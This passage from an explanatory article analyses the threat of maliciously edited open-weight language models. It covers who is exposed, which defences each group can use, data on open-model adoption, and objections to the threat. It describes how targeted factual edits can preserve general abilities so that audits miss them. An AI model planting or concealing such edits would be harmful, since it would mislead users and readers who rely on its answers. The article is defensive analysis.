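| Creators | Low | High | High |
| Finetuners | Low | High | Medium |
| Direct users | Medium | High | Medium |
| Indirect users | High | High | Medium |

Vulnerability depends mainly on skill and on how people choose a model. Creators have the technical skill to protect themselves against everyone except their own employees. Finetuners know the field and rely on trustworthy models. Direct users can run a model but may pick one from an untrustworthy source, hoping for better results in their field. Indirect users don't know where a text came from.

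Youssef and colleagues expect all four groups to interest attackers. Creators publish capable models that anyone can alter, finetuned models give attackers access to the members of one profession, and indirect users are attractive targets because they are so vulnerable. They give no separate reason for their rating of direct users.

The impact is high for creators because everyone else relies on their models, and medium for the other groups. An edited finetuned model harms its users and those who read its output. Direct users pass falsehoods on to their readers, and indirect users repeat them to acquaintances, which can affect public opinion.

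### Problems with the ratings

These ratings are expert judgements from a position paper. They aren't based on measurements, and the paper doesn't define the difference between medium and high. Attack likelihood is rated high for every group, so it can't explain any difference between them. The high rating also has little support in the public record, which contains no malicious factual edits outside research. It makes more sense as an estimate of how attractive an attack would be than of how often attacks happen.

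Each group's impact rating includes harm to other people. If an edited base model misleads a patient about a drug, the patient's injury adds to the impact rating of the creator, the finetuner and the clinician who used the model. Creators can therefore have the highest rating without suffering the most, since they lose some of their reputation while the patient may lose their health.

Of the vulnerability ratings, the low one for finetuners is the most doubtful because it assumes that they choose trustworthy base models. In a review of its own platform, Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers accounted for 39 percent of downloads in 2025, up from 17 percent before 2022. Many of these developers compress, adapt and republish other people's base models, so a finetuner who needs a version that fits a particular graphics card may well get it from a stranger. A finetuner who does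 so is about as exposed as a direct user.

### Five causes of unequal exposure

Knowing that a model was involved matters most, because nobody investigates a model they don't know about. Creators, finetuners and direct users know, but indirect users often don't.

People who choose which model they use can stop using one they become suspicious of. A journalist can switch to another model the same day, but the journalist's readers can't make that choice. People who can choose may also do so hastily. According to data covered in TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* from Vercel, whose AI Gateway passes requests from applications to many different models, teams adopt new models within days of release and stay with them for an average of four weeks, which leaves little time to examine one.

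Most technical defences also require access to the weights and hidden states, which users of a remote model don't have.

People who have the weights are much better off if they also have a clean copy to compare them with. Creators have the original, and finetuners and direct users can usually download it if the publisher has truthfully named the model their copy came from. If their copy has lower numerical precision, almost every weight will differ from the original, so an investigator has to convert the original in the same way before comparing the two. When an employee edits a model before its release, outsiders may have no clean copy.

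Skill and computing power matter too, but other people can supply them more easily. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a program can compare two models of that size one matrix at a time on an ordinary laptop. A platform could run this comparison for every user who names the original model. Training a detector takes more computing power than comparing weights, because someone has to make edits and run the model on many questions.

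### Which group can use which defence

The next table separates direct users who run a model on their own machines from those who query a remote one, because their options differ so much. "With skill" means that the user has the necessary files but may not know how to use them.

| Defence | Creators | Finetuners | Direct users, own machine | Direct users, remote model | Indirect users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
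| Compare the file's hash with the official one | Yes | Yes, before full fine-tuning | Yes, for an unmodified release | No | No |
| Subtract the original weights | Yes | With the original | With the original and skill | No | No |
| Train a detector on hidden states | Yes | Yes | With skill | No | No |
| Trace or reverse an edit in the weights | Yes | Yes | With skill | No | No |
| Compare answers with those of a trusted copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if one is available | No |
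| Switch to another model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Look up the claim in an independent source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Creators are the best protected, followed by finetuners, direct users with their own copy, direct users of a remote model, and indirect users. Each group can use every defence available to the groups after it, though sometimes under stricter conditions, so the order doesn't depend on which defences one considers most important. This order agrees with the vulnerability ratings but separates creators from finetuners, because finetuners may not have the original model.

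Available defences don't always work well. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and were more than 400 million downloads ahead by March 2026. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Yet reversal methods have often done worse on Qwen2.5 than on the older American models researchers usually test.

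The table also says nothing about how likely each group is to encounter an edit. A fuller estimate would be

chance of being misled = chance of getting the planted answer × chance of not catching it

Suppose one in 1,000 people who download a model gets a copy with an edit that affects their question, and 20 percent of them catch the false answer. The chance of being misled is 0.001 × 0.8, or 8 in 10,000. If an official remote service has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing such an edit, and only 5 percent of its users would catch the error, their chance of being misled is slightly below 1 in 100,000. In this invented example, people who are better at catching false answers are still at greater risk because they get their models from less reliable sources.

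Indirect users benefit from checks by other people. A false claim reaches them only if the journalist and the editor both miss it. Their high vulnerability rating reflects how little they can do to protect themselves, but they could be less likely to be misled than the journalist who used the model.

### The objection that most people use closed models

Youssef and colleagues accept that most people use closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers control the training, but they don't accept that this makes the risk from edited copies of open-weight models small.

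Figures from 2025 supported the objection. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investment firm, estimated that 13 percent of companies' AI workloads used open-source models, down from 19 percent six months earlier. Since then, application developers have shifted towards open-weight models. These are their shares of the traffic on Vercel's gateway in 2026:

| Month | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
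| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | Over 71% | About 23% |

The figures up to July come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figures come from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. The September figures are second-hand, from Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. Open-weight models are cheap, so their share of spending is much lower than their share of tokens.

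The trend is similar on OpenRouter, another gateway. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models processed about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. A year later, two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, processed 80 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in one week, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

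OpenRouter's figures don't show that ordinary users have moved away from closed products. Yicai Global points out that the figures exclude consumer apps, requests sent directly to a model's developer, and models that organizations run on their own machines. They therefore leave out most ChatGPT users, as well as journalists who run models on their laptops.

A large share of open-weight traffic also doesn't mean that many people use altered copies. Vercel counts models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, which all serve their own models at scale. When DeepSeek answers a request on its own servers, it presumably uses its official weights. Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of open-model use on OpenRouter was for roleplay and storytelling, where a false fact usually does less harm than in a medical answer.

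Youssef and colleagues reply that journalists and privacy-conscious organizations prefer models they can run themselves. Surveys support the general point. Mozilla lists cost and privacy as developers' top reasons for choosing a model. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* includes data privacy and the ability to audit a model among the reasons for adopting open weights. Neither source shows how many journalists or clinicians run such models, or where they download them.

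People can also use an open-weight model without choosing one, because developers build products on these models. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports on a May 2026 survey, conducted with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers adding AI to their applications. Seventy-nine percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both. Of those using open models, 51 percent had them in production, compared with 63 percent of those using closed models. This means about 40 percent of all the developers surveyed had open models in production and 45 percent had closed ones. Vercel found that DeepSeek's share of the tokens used by personal assistants more than tripled in July 2026. Users of these assistants may not know which model they are using.

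Youssef and colleagues note that employees could also edit a closed model, but this part of the reply shows only that such an attack is possible.

The objection probably still holds for people who use only the best-known chatbots. It is weaker than it was in 2025 for people who use other AI products, but nobody has published the share of answers that come from copies altered by someone other than the creator, which would settle the matter. Downloads from independent developers are the closest available measure, but a poor one. Automated systems inflate the counts, and about half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, which suggests that many altered copies reach very few people.

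### The objection that editing adds nothing new

Unedited models already repeat misinformation and show bias, and they may contain backdoors. Youssef and colleagues consider the objection that editing only amplifies these risks, which users should guard against anyway.

The objection is right about the most reliable defence, since looking up a claim in an independent source works equally well against edits and ordinary mistakes. A given wrong dose also harms a patient equally in both cases.

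Youssef and colleagues reply that an edit can be more targeted, and that many checks for bias and misinformation look for systematic patterns that an edited model may not show. Mao and colleagues assume an attacker who preserves the model's general abilities so that answers to unrelated questions don't reveal the edit.

A calculation supports the reply for a single fact. Suppose an auditor asks a model 1,000 varied questions, and the model normally gets 10 percent of them wrong. The auditor expects about 100 errors, but the count will typically vary by 9 or 10 depending on which questions are chosen. If one question concerns the edited fact, the expected count rises to about 101, so the auditor can't tell from the total that anything has changed.

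The reply is weaker for bias, because a single planted stereotype can change a model's answers enough that a broad bias test can detect the change. Youssef and colleagues also cite no experiment in which an existing check for bias or misinformation missed an edited model, so their claim about those checks remains a prediction.

Editing changes what users can conclude from experience. Someone who has asked a model hundreds of questions about medicine has a fair idea of how often it makes ordinary mistakes. But they can't conclude much from that experience about a copy from another publisher, even if the copy gives the same answers to almost every question.

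Asking a second model might work better against a planted falsehood than against an ordinary mistake, because models that learned from the same web pages can share a misconception, while an edit affects only the altered model and models derived from it. If two models from different creators disagree about a drug's maximum dose, the user at least has a reason to look it up.
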